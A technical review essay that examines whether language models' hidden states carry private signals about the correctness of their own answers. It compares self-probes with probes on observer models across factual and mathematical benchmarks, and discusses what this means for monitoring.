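A general predictor can also be used for selective answering, in which a system gives an answer only if the answer's score is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, a system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of them wrong has 60 per cent coverage and 5 per cent risk. At 5 per cent risk, the general predictor allowed 30.0 per cent more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8 per cent more than a specific predictor. The second comparison is fairer, because Llama's untrained confidence was barely informative, with an AUC of 0.584.

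### What fine-tuning changes

A probe can only reweight the numbers in an existing hidden state. Xiao and colleagues instead used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps a model's original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. These matrices change the hidden states, so an observer can learn to compute features that a probe would not have found in its original states. Fine-tuning is therefore a good way to measure how much an outsider can learn from public text.

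Comparing fine-tuned predictors is a weaker test of what the target's own hidden states contain than comparing probes. The self-predictor reads the question in a different prompt and with altered weights, so its hidden states are not the ones that led to the answer. It also has to express any private information through its "yes" or "no", and training may favour public cues that are easier to learn. So a tie between fine-tuned predictors doesn't imply a tie between a self-probe and an external probe.

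### Evidence that models can predict themselves better

A similar swap gave a different result when the models predicted what they would say instead of whether they would be right. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about properties of their hypothetical answers. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second character of its output would be "u". They fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples, then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

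Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6 per cent. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

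Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without new training on questions about itself, GPT-4o predicted its changed behaviour with 35.4 per cent accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7 per cent.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the answer internally and then reading off the requested property. This would explain why the models failed on properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway their own answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

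Correctness differs from these properties because it depends on the world as well as the model. A model can simulate its answer to predict which birth year it will give for A. A. Milne without knowing whether that year is right. Binder and colleagues point out that simulation could still help, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent could report that as its confidence. An observer that can't reproduce those probabilities would lack this information, so a private signal about factual questions is plausible. An early comparison of two models by Kadavath and colleagues gives limited support for it.

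### The dispute over introspection

One objection to Binder and colleagues' result is that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model may predict itself best only because the other model is so unlike it, and a near-copy might do equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences with its reply when asked about the sentences' grammar. After accounting for how similar the models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

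The two experiments don't directly conflict, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. But the objection matters for monitoring, because if similarity explains the advantage, an outside observer with a model similar enough to the target could recover much of the same information.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that the result meets the condition of privileged access. But they argue that introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, which simulating an answer does not require. A simulated answer that outsiders can't reproduce is useful for predicting correctness whether or not producing it counts as introspection.

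Later experiments in which models predict each other have mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict how often a change to the prompt would change an answer. Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting themselves. In a similar test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted each other as well as themselves. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones.

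Some of the disagreement may come from the type of behaviour being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own predictions (0.24). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute a property of one answer as it processes the prompt, but that no single pass through the network represents a rate across many situations. Correctness on one question is closer to a property of one answer, so their result is only weak evidence against a private signal of correctness.

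Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They compared a model's own confidence, sampled 20 times, with the average of one yes-or-no judgement from every model. The group average predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven comparisons, and the seventh was almost a tie. On the MATH benchmark, for example, GPT-4o's own confidence predicted its correctness with an AUC of 0.630, compared with 0.742 for the group average.

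Some models seemed able to predict their own success in mathematics, but Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solved the problem before stating whether they could. All these judgements were stated confidence, which may leave out information that a probe could find in the hidden states.

### What equal averages can hide

A private signal that helps on only some questions has little effect on the overall AUC. Suppose a self-predictor has private information about a tenth of the questions the target answers correctly and a tenth of those it answers incorrectly, perhaps those where the target has only partly memorised a name. About 19 per cent of the pairs that determine the AUC then include at least one such question. If the information raises the share of those pairs in the right order from 75 to 80 per cent, the overall AUC rises by 0.19 × 0.05, or just under 0.01. Qwen's average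 lead over Llama in the question-only swap was about twice that, so a slightly stronger observer could hide the signal completely.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence from a record of its graded past attempts. In tests on four models and nine benchmarks, another model's record usually worked nearly as well as the model's own, but it failed where the two models' errors differed.

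## Testing on questions where two models disagree

Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions right and wrong. On those questions, anything that predicts whether an observer model is correct also predicts whether the target model is, so a private signal in the target adds little. Ashuach and colleagues looked for a private signal on the questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly, which they call the disagreement subset.

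### Models, questions and probes

The three main targets were Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and each also served as an observer for the other two. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model, served only as an observer because it doesn't answer questions. In a further test, Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B as both a target and an observer. It is about four times the size of the other models, so it should represent a question's public features in more detail and provide a stronger baseline for the self-probes.

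Three of the five datasets test factual recall. These are TriviaQA (10,000 questions), HotpotQA (10,000) and Mintaka (4,000). HotpotQA's questions are meant to require facts from several documents, but here the models had to answer from memory. The other two datasets, MATH (10,000 problems) and GSM1K (about 1,000 grade-school problems), test mathematics. The models could write up to 32 tokens for a factual question and up to 2,048 for a mathematical one, which left room for full working. The probes read only the question.

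Ashuach and colleagues averaged the AUCs over every fifth layer and the final one. The advantage of a model's own hidden states is the premium gap:

premium gap = AUC of the self-probe − AUC of the best external probe

The definition is strict, since one of several observers may outperform the self-probe by chance. The researchers also repeated the experiments with a small neural network in place of logistic regression, in case the private signal was too complicated for a linear probe, and found the same pattern.

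### Results on all the questions

On the full factual datasets, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting its own success. With the 32-billion-parameter model among the observers, Gemma's premium gap was 0.017 on Mintaka, 0.018 on TriviaQA and 0.021 on HotpotQA, all statistically significant. The gaps for the other three targets ranged from −0.014 to 0.002, so the best observer predicted their success about as well as their own hidden states did, or slightly better.

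Gemma's lead may have nothing to do with self-knowledge, because its hidden states were also unusually good at predicting whether the other models were correct. Averaging over several target models cancels much of this kind of general advantage, and the three smaller models' nine gaps on factual questions average 0.003.

In mathematics, the self-probes had no clear lead over outside observers. On GSM1K, the self-probe trailed the best observer for all four targets, by 0.011 to 0.025. On MATH, the gaps at the best layer ranged from −0.016 to 0.004. Even the embedding model matched the self-probes. These near-ties fit what Xiao and colleagues had found with fine-tuned predictors. Taken alone, they suggest that a model's hidden states contain no special information about whether its answers are correct.

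### How agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach and colleagues thought that conclusion was premature. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. Some of this agreement is due to chance (two unrelated models that each get 80 per cent right would agree on 68 per cent of questions), but one model's success is still a good guide to another's.

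Two things could explain why Gemma's hidden states predict Llama's correctness as well as Llama's own do. Perhaps neither model has a private signal, and Gemma represents the difficulty of questions better. Or perhaps both have one, and Gemma's private signal about its own success serves as a stand-in for Llama's. Results on the full datasets can't show which explanation is right.

A small example shows how well an observer's own correctness can stand in for the target's. Suppose two models, an observer and a target, answer 100 questions. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, and each is right alone on 10. Suppose the observer's hidden state has a feature equal to 1 when the observer will be right and 0 when it will be wrong, and contains no other information about the target.

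The target is right on 50 questions. The feature is 1 on 40 of them and 0 on the other 10. On the 50 questions the target gets wrong, the feature is 1 on 10 and 0 on 40. That makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

- in 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, the correct answer has the higher score;
- in 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, the incorrect answer has the higher score;
- in the remaining 800 pairs the scores are tied, and each tie counts as half.

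The AUC is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.8. The feature describes a different model, yet its AUC is higher than that of most question-only probes in these experiments.

If we keep only the 20 questions on which the models disagree, the feature is 0 on all 10 that the target gets right and 1 on all 10 that it gets wrong. Every wrong answer therefore scores higher than every right answer, so the AUC is 0.

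This reversal explains why Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and scored them only on the subset. Within the subset, one model's grades are the opposite of the other's. A probe trained there could learn that the target fails whenever the observer succeeds, and the same feature would then score a perfect 1. A probe trained on all the questions learns instead that the target succeeds whenever the observer does, a rule that works on 80 questions and fails on 20.

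Stated confidence also tracks correctness less closely when questions on which most models agree are removed. Moran and Whiting scored each question on how confident their 20 models tended to be and on how well they tended to do. On general-knowledge questions, the two scores correlated at 0.591. When they dropped the questions on which more than 90 per cent or fewer than 10 per cent of the models were right, or were confident, the correlation fell to 0.230. On MATH it fell from 0.209 to zero. Removing the easiest and hardest questions would weaken almost any correlation of this kind, so the fall is not entirely due to poor self-assessment by the models. But it suggests that much of the apparent success of such predictions comes from questions that are easy for nearly every model or hard for nearly every model.

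### The gaps on the disagreement subsets

The table gives the premium gap on the disagreement subsets, averaged over layers, with Qwen3-32B among the observers. The percentage in brackets is how much of the difference between the best observer's AUC and a perfect AUC the self-probe closes.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 (5.1%) | 0.034 (6.8%) | 0.025 (4.8%) | −0.010 (−3.0%) |
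| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 (6.4%) | 0.018 (3.5%) | 0.020 (4.2%) | −0.011 (−1.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 (3.2%) | 0.015 (3.4%) | 0.015 (3.4%) | −0.004 (−0.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 (−0.1%) | 0.022 (4.1%) | 0.015 (3.2%) | −0.009 (−2.0%) |

On their project page, Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual result as a premium gap of about 5 per cent. That figure refers to the percentages in brackets, not a difference of 0.05 in AUC. The factual differences in the table range from 0.015 to 0.034, except for Qwen3-32B on Mintaka, where the difference is zero. They are larger at the best layer, reaching 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA, though Qwen3-32B's are only 0.005 on Mintaka and 0.012 on TriviaQA.

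The bracketed percentages also make it possible to work out the AUCs themselves. The share made up is

share = gap / (1 − AUC of the best external probe)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.5, so the best observer's probe had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own probe had an AUC of about 0.53. The other factual self-probes had AUCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.57 on these subsets, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on the full datasets, so any private signal the self-probes found is weak.

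The gap on factual questions is fairly consistent, though. In the main comparison, which excluded Qwen3-32B, all nine factual gaps were significant with both kinds of probe. When Qwen3-32B was added to the observers, the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B on Mintaka were no longer significant, and Qwen3-32B itself had no gap on that dataset. Mintaka's subsets contain only 805 to 973 questions for each pair of smaller models, about half as many as those of the other two factual datasets, so a small effect is harder to detect. The significance test probably makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are, because it treats the ten parts of each dataset as independent even though the probes for any two parts share most of their training questions.

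The gaps are positive for all three smaller models, so a difference in general ability can't explain them. The same reasoning applied when Llama and GPT-4o each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

However, a gap between two models isn't enough to tell which of them has the signal. If only Gemma's hidden states contain one, Gemma's probe does better than Llama's when Gemma is the target. But Llama's probe does better when Llama is the target, even though it has no private information, because Gemma's probe relies on a feature that is misleading on every question in the subset. Since self-probes did better for every pair of the three models, at least two of the models presumably have a signal.

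### What a monitor would gain

The comparison on the subset puts external probes at a disadvantage by design. When the questions on which the models agreed were removed, the score of the feature that tracked the observer's success fell from 0.8 to 0, while a coin toss would score 0.5. The feature was still just as useful for monitoring the target on all 100 questions.

Suppose that in the 100-question example, the target's hidden state also has a private feature. For four fifths of the questions in each group, this feature correctly indicates whether the target will succeed: 32 of the 40 that both models get right, 32 of the 40 that both get wrong, 8 of the 10 that only the target gets right, and 8 of the 10 that only the other model gets right. A monitor could use either feature or add them.

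| Predictor | AUC, all 100 questions | AUC, disagreement subset |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's feature | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Target's private feature | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The two added together | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Replacing the observer's feature with the target's does not improve the monitor, because both have an AUC of 0.80. Yet the gap between them on the subset is 0.80, which greatly overstates any benefit. Using both features raises the AUC by 0.10, but the combined predictor, the best available, does worse than chance on the subset.

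Part of the reason is that the subset accounts for few of the pairs that determine the overall AUC. In the example, only 100 (10 × 10) of the 2,500 pairs, or 4 per cent, consist of two questions on which the models disagree. An improvement of 0.034 on those pairs, the largest in the layer-averaged results, would raise the overall AUC by just over 0.001. Any larger gain would have to come from pairs with at least one question on which the models agree, and the subset contains no information about those pairs.

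In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) fine-tuned three image-reading models to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts. They then asked each model which of two kinds of task, neither included in its training, it would do better on. The models chose correctly in 48 to 68 per cent of pairs, weighted by the difference in accuracy, while choosing by the average accuracy of other models was correct in 94 to 96 per cent.

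Kim and Moon also scored the pairs in which a model's actual order was the reverse of the other models' average. By construction, the average was wrong on all of these pairs. The fine-tuned models were right on 39 to 63 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The other models' average was far more useful overall, but self-prediction would appear to have a large advantage if only these pairs were considered.

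A more direct way to measure what a target's hidden states would add is to train one probe on the observer's states and another on both models' states, and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this method for research on grammar. With B for the baseline representation and h for the one under study, the measure is

gain = performance of [B and h] − performance of [B alone]

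They give the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on that representation would do worse than a baseline probe given only the word. Comparing the two directly would make the representation appear worthless, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. In their tests on ELMo, an early language model, the conditional method raised the estimate of what the top layer encodes about parts of speech beyond the word itself from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

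Ashuach and colleagues' probes read the hidden states of one model at a time, so their experiments don't provide this number. Calculating it would require a further control. Two models' representations of the same public features may predict better together than either alone because their errors partly cancel. The gain from adding the target's states should therefore be credited to private information only if it exceeds the gain from adding a second observer's states.

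*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured gains of this kind over a different baseline, a detector that used information from the target's output. One task involved identifiers that may or may not exist in a fixed knowledge base. Hidden states alone detected errors better on this task than on multiple-choice questions, but adding them to the output-based detector raised its AUC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on the multiple-choice questions. The gains were smaller on the identifier task mostly because there was less room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the multiple-choice gains are large enough to make much difference to a monitor.

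Ashuach and colleagues suggest that their result could be useful for monitoring because a model's activations carry signals that black-box tools miss. The gaps on factual questions support this claim, at least for the observers tested here. For a monitor that must choose between a self-probe and an external probe, the relevant figures are those from the full datasets, where the self-probe's advantage was 0.02 for one model and about zero or negative for the others.

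### Harder questions as an alternative explanation

Questions on which two models disagree are probably not typical. Many will be near the limit of what both models know, where a slightly different training set would have changed the answer. Ashuach and colleagues considered whether hidden states differ on such questions in a way that favours self-probes for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. They reply that harder questions should then hurt self-probes and external probes equally, but performance fell substantially more for the external probes, and the self-probes kept an advantage.

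The reply is weaker than it sounds, because both probes lost most of their predictive power on the subset, and the observer's lost only slightly more. The reported percentages again imply approximate AUCs. On TriviaQA, Gemma's AUC for its own answers fell from about 0.75 on all the questions to 0.53 on the subset, while the best observer's fell from about 0.73 to 0.50. The selection of questions would also produce a slightly larger loss for observers if their probes relied at all on signs of the observers' own success, as in the 100-question example.

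That mechanism still requires a private signal, so it doesn't support the idea that the gap merely reflects how difficult the questions are. But it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, because an unknown part of the gap comes from errors the mechanism causes in the observer's probe.

Ashuach and colleagues' existing data would allow a fairer comparison of Llama's self-probe with Gemma's external probe, by scoring both on the questions where Llama and Qwen disagree. This would still exclude questions that are easy or hard for most models, but the selection would depend on Qwen's answers instead of Gemma's. It would put Gemma's probe at a disadvantage only to the extent that Gemma and Qwen make the same mistakes. If Llama's probe still did better, the case for a private signal in Llama would be much stronger.

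Another method keeps all the data and subtracts what the models share. Kim and Moon did this by fitting a line that predicts a model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average. The distance from the line is the part of the accuracy specific to that model. They fitted a second line to the predictions in the same way, then correlated the two sets of distances. A predictor that follows only shared difficulty scores zero on this measure.

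Kim and Moon used this measure to compare probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on those of two other models. Across kinds of task, none of the three models' own states reliably predicted its particular weaknesses. For degraded images, one model's own states predicted its weaknesses with a correlation of 0.44, while the other two models' states predicted them with correlations of 0.35 and 0.33, a difference well within the margin of error. Kim and Moon had only 31 kinds of task and about 100 image conditions, and they caution that their probes may have missed a signal for lack of data. Their predictions also concern average accuracy on a type of task, so a model's luck in retrieving a single fact would average out.

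### What the tie in mathematics implies

Because the subset puts external probes at a disadvantage, a tie there is stronger evidence against private signals than a tie on the full dataset. If either model's hidden states contained a strong signal about its own success in mathematics, the self-probe should have scored higher than the external probe. On MATH, it scored 0.004 to 0.011 lower for all four targets when averaged over layers, and the gaps at the best layer were between −0.007 and 0.011.

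The MATH subsets are also large enough to be informative, with 2,519 to 2,967 problems for each pair of smaller models. If each model got half of those problems right, chance alone would move a probe's AUC by about 0.01 in either direction. The test would therefore probably have detected a private advantage of 0.03, such as Gemma had on TriviaQA, but it might have missed one of 0.01. The smallest factual gaps were only 0.015, so calling the advantage "present" for facts and "absent" for mathematics overstates the contrast.

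GSM1K adds little to this evidence because its subsets contain just 142, 186 and 216 problems. With 142 problems evenly split, chance moves an AUC by about 0.05. At the best layer, the best observer beat the self-probe by 0.090 to 0.145 for the three smaller targets. For Qwen3-32B, the self-probe was ahead by 0.015. The observers' large leads may partly reflect luck, because choosing the best of several observers and layers gives them more chances to benefit from it than the self-probe has, and luck matters more in small subsets.

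On MATH, the percentages imply AUCs of about 0.66 for the self-probe and 0.67 for the best observer when the target is Gemma. For Llama, they imply 0.38 and 0.39, well below chance. Within a disagreement subset, the two models' grades are opposites, so a ranking with an AUC of 0.65 for one model has an AUC of 0.35 for the other. A probe that mostly ranked problems by general difficulty could therefore do well for one target and badly for the other. For example, the problems that only the weaker model solves are often hard, while those that only it gets wrong tend to be easier, so a difficulty ranking would tend to place its wrong answers above its correct ones. The self-probe and the best observer gave nearly the same result for each target, which suggests that both relied on the same public ranking.

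Ashuach and colleagues' results support the claim that, before a target model begins to solve a math problem, an observer model's hidden states predict the target's success about as well as the target's own do. This is narrower than their description of correctness in mathematics as externally observable, and both predictions can be poor. On the full GSM1K set, the best observer had an AUC of about 0.7 for the three smaller targets but only about 0.56 for Qwen3-32B, whose own hidden states were also weak predictors.

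Mistakes that a model makes while working through a solution may be impossible to predict from the question. If two models each have an even chance of making an arithmetic slip in a long solution, they will disagree on half of such problems, and those problems will end up in the disagreement subset. No probe on the question could predict which model will slip, unless the cause is already present in that model's hidden state when it finishes reading. The test would then show a tie even if each model developed a clear private sign of trouble a few lines into its solution.

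Some evidence suggests that hidden states become more informative once the model has begun its solution. In one experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens. However, the sample included only 45 incorrect answers, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every method of reading the visible text. The additional information may therefore be just as available to an observer that reads the partial solution.

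## Why factual recall and mathematics give different results

On questions where two models disagree, a target's own hidden states predicted its success slightly better than an observer's did when the questions were factual, but not when they were mathematical. One possible reason is that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model happened to memorise, whereas what makes a mathematical problem difficult is in the problem itself, where any model can read it. Another is that a model recalls a fact almost as soon as it has read the question but has to work out a mathematical solution, so its hidden state at the end of the problem may not yet indicate how that work will go. The contrast may instead come from the test itself, if it used too few problems or if the observers happened to be good at mathematics.

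### Single facts and general skills

The models that Ashuach and colleagues tested disagreed on about 25 per cent of mathematical problems and 20 per cent of factual questions. Similar models would rarely disagree in mathematics if the problem alone decided success, so the simplest version of the memory explanation can't be right.

A better explanation is that mathematics depends on general skills and factual recall on single facts. An external probe can learn that a target is weak at geometry, because the observer only has to recognise geometry problems. But the target's record on ten thousand other questions is little help in predicting whether it has memorised which musical opened on 10 December 1993. Any trace of that memory would be in the target's own hidden state.

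Ashuach and colleagues looked for such a trace by computing the premium gap on the disagreement subsets at each of the six or seven layers they probed. For factual questions, the gap was about zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network. On MATH it fluctuated around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative.

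The pattern across layers on factual questions fits the idea that the signal comes from retrieving a fact, which takes a model several layers. This is weak evidence, because almost any signal about a question's meaning would grow with depth. The observer's signs of its own success mislead its probe on every question in the subset. These signs presumably grow with depth too, which would widen the gap.

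The flat profile on MATH is more informative because it suggests that averaging over layers did not hide a signal confined to a few of them. The negative gaps on GSM1K are harder to explain. If outside observers can predict mathematical success as well as the target model can, or if success is not yet determined when the prediction is made, the gap should be zero. Either some observers represent word problems better than the targets do, or the subsets are too small to give a stable result.

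### What names and nouns reveal

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the prediction depends on what a question mentions. They extracted its names and noun phrases and put them into a sentence beginning "This text discusses". The target model read this sentence instead of the question, and a probe on its hidden states predicted whether the target had answered the original question correctly. Since chance is 0.5, the share of the signal that survives is

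share = (AUC from names and nouns − 0.5) / (AUC from the full question − 0.5)

For example, if the AUC is 0.76 with the full question and 0.695 with the names and nouns, the share of the AUC above 0.5 that remains is 0.195 / 0.26, or 75 per cent. The actual shares were 75.0 per cent on TriviaQA, 73.5 on HotpotQA, 53.7 on Mintaka and 75.6 on MATH. On GSM1K none of it remained, and the AUC was about 0.49.

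On Mintaka, the form of the question, such as whether it is a yes-or-no question, also predicts success. Stripping the question removes that cue, which would explain Mintaka's lower figure. On MATH, words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic and roughly how advanced the problem is, but in grade-school problems, a phrase such as "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps the solution needs or how awkward the numbers are.

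The control therefore separates GSM1K from all the other datasets, rather than separating mathematics from factual recall. The MATH result supports the idea that success on MATH depends on general skills, since any model can recognise the topic. The factual results have two possible explanations: a name could help because the person is famous, which is public, or because the particular model has stored something about that person, which may not be public. Ashuach and colleagues gave the stripped text only to the target models. Also giving it to the observers would show whether the names alone produce a premium gap.

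### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that, on factual questions, a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored information, not whether its answer is true.

Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Llama completed 3,506 correctly. The researchers divided the wrong completions, or hallucinations, into two kinds. In an associated hallucination, the model relies on a strong but misleading link to the subject. It might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has little information stored about the subject and produces something plausible, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston.

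To distinguish associated from unassociated mistakes, Cheang and colleagues blocked the attention steps that carry information from the subject's name to later tokens, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed a mistake as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated mistakes.

They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of mistake. The table gives the AUCs for a probe on the hidden state just before the answer, for the probability of the answer alone, and for the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views alone.

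| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A probe on the hidden state detects mistakes made without stored knowledge well, but it is poor at detecting mistakes made with it. The 0.69 for these associated mistakes may even overstate how well the probe detects them. Each one had to depend on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so a probe could partly separate the two groups by the strength of that dependence.

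Page views are public, yet they reach 0.87 for Llama's unassociated mistakes, compared with 0.93 for the hidden state. Much of what a self-probe appears to learn about the target's memory could therefore come from how well known the subject is. An observer model would probably close some of the remaining 0.06 gap, since it can represent fame in more detail than page views do.

This would explain why the factual premium gap is so small. Whether recall succeeded is in principle private to the model, but an outside observer can usually predict it from how famous the subject is. Fame is presumably a poorer guide on the disagreement subset, where one model has the fact and a similar model doesn't, and there the self-probes' AUCs fell to between about 0.48 and 0.57. Those figures should have been much higher if the hidden states that Ashuach and colleagues read had clearly recorded successful recall.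 They may have read the states too early, because they took them from the last token of the question, and chat prompts often put formatting tokens between the question and the answer.

Llama made associated mistakes more often on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Among the least-viewed subjects, 5 per cent of its completions were correct, 1 per cent were associated mistakes and 94 per cent were unassociated mistakes. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. Associated mistakes therefore made up about 1 per cent of all mistakes on the least-viewed subjects and 29 per cent on the most-viewed. Models trained on similar text may well share many of these misleading associations. When two models share one, both would be wrong and the question would not enter the disagreement subset.

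The weakness also appears when a model is fine-tuned to refuse questions. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated mistakes, while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those that led to associated mistakes. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated mistakes instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions that led to such mistakes.

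These results favour the memory explanation, but only the part about factual recall, because Cheang and colleagues didn't test mathematics. They didn't test observer models either, so their results can't show how much of the recall signal is unavailable to outside observers.

### How much is settled before the solution begins

A slip made partway through a long solution is effectively random for a probe on the question, even when the model always chooses the most probable next token and the outcome is therefore strictly determined. This limits how well any such probe can do. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, and a probe predicts these rates exactly. The easier problems account for 64 per cent of the model's correct answers (0.9 / 1.4) and 17 per cent of its mistakes (0.1 / 0.6). If each correct answer is paired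 with each mistake, the correct answer has the higher score in 54 per cent of pairs and the same score in another 40 per cent. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.40/2 = 0.74.

Models rarely have the answer to a multi-step problem at the start. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two small Qwen models after the first step of grade-school problems and asked for the answer at once. The models could correctly answer fewer than 5 per cent of the problems they eventually solved at that point. However, a model can be certain to solve a problem before it has the answer, just as a person can be sure of getting a long multiplication right before working it out, so predicting success only requires a sign that the model can solve the problem.

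Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how many failures were still avoidable at the start. They collected wrong solutions that two Qwen3 reasoning models (4 and 8 billion parameters) had given to hard problems. They cut each solution at many points, including before the first step, and had the model continue from each cut, usually eight or sixteen times. If the success rate did not exceed 10 per cent from any cut, they counted the problem as beyond the model.

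In more than half of the wrong solutions, the outcome was nearly settled before the model wrote anything, which is evidence that timing isn't the whole explanation. In the others, the model either passed a point, usually late in the solution, after which it almost never recovered, or could still have succeeded from every cut tested. But the problems were chosen to be hard, and problems too hard for one model are often too hard for similar models. A disagreement subset would exclude those problems, so a larger share of its failures would be avoidable, and timing matters more for avoidable failures.

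Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, directly compared predictions made before and after the solution. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and a BERT-based classifier that read only the text. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Target and problems | Probe, before | Probe, at the end | BERT, before | BERT, at the end |
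|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 60.0 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, algebra | 64.7 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

The probes' average accuracy rose only from 68 to 74 per cent, and for Llama on olympiad problems it didn't rise at all. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which linear probes were already good at predicting eventual correctness after only a few tokens of reasoning.

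These results suggest that much of the outcome is settled early, but a flat curve can also mean that the probe reads solutions poorly. The probes misjudged about a quarter of complete solutions, and timing cannot explain those errors because the correctness of a complete solution is already fixed. However, success became harder to predict from the question when GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, as expected under the timing explanation. Timing therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the missing signal in mathematics.

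### Probes at intermediate answers

If a private signal develops while a model works, probes should detect it partway through the solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Such models often reach an answer, check it and try another approach. The researchers split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" into passages with one intermediate answer each. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the answers, then trained a small neural network to predict the grades from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of each passage.

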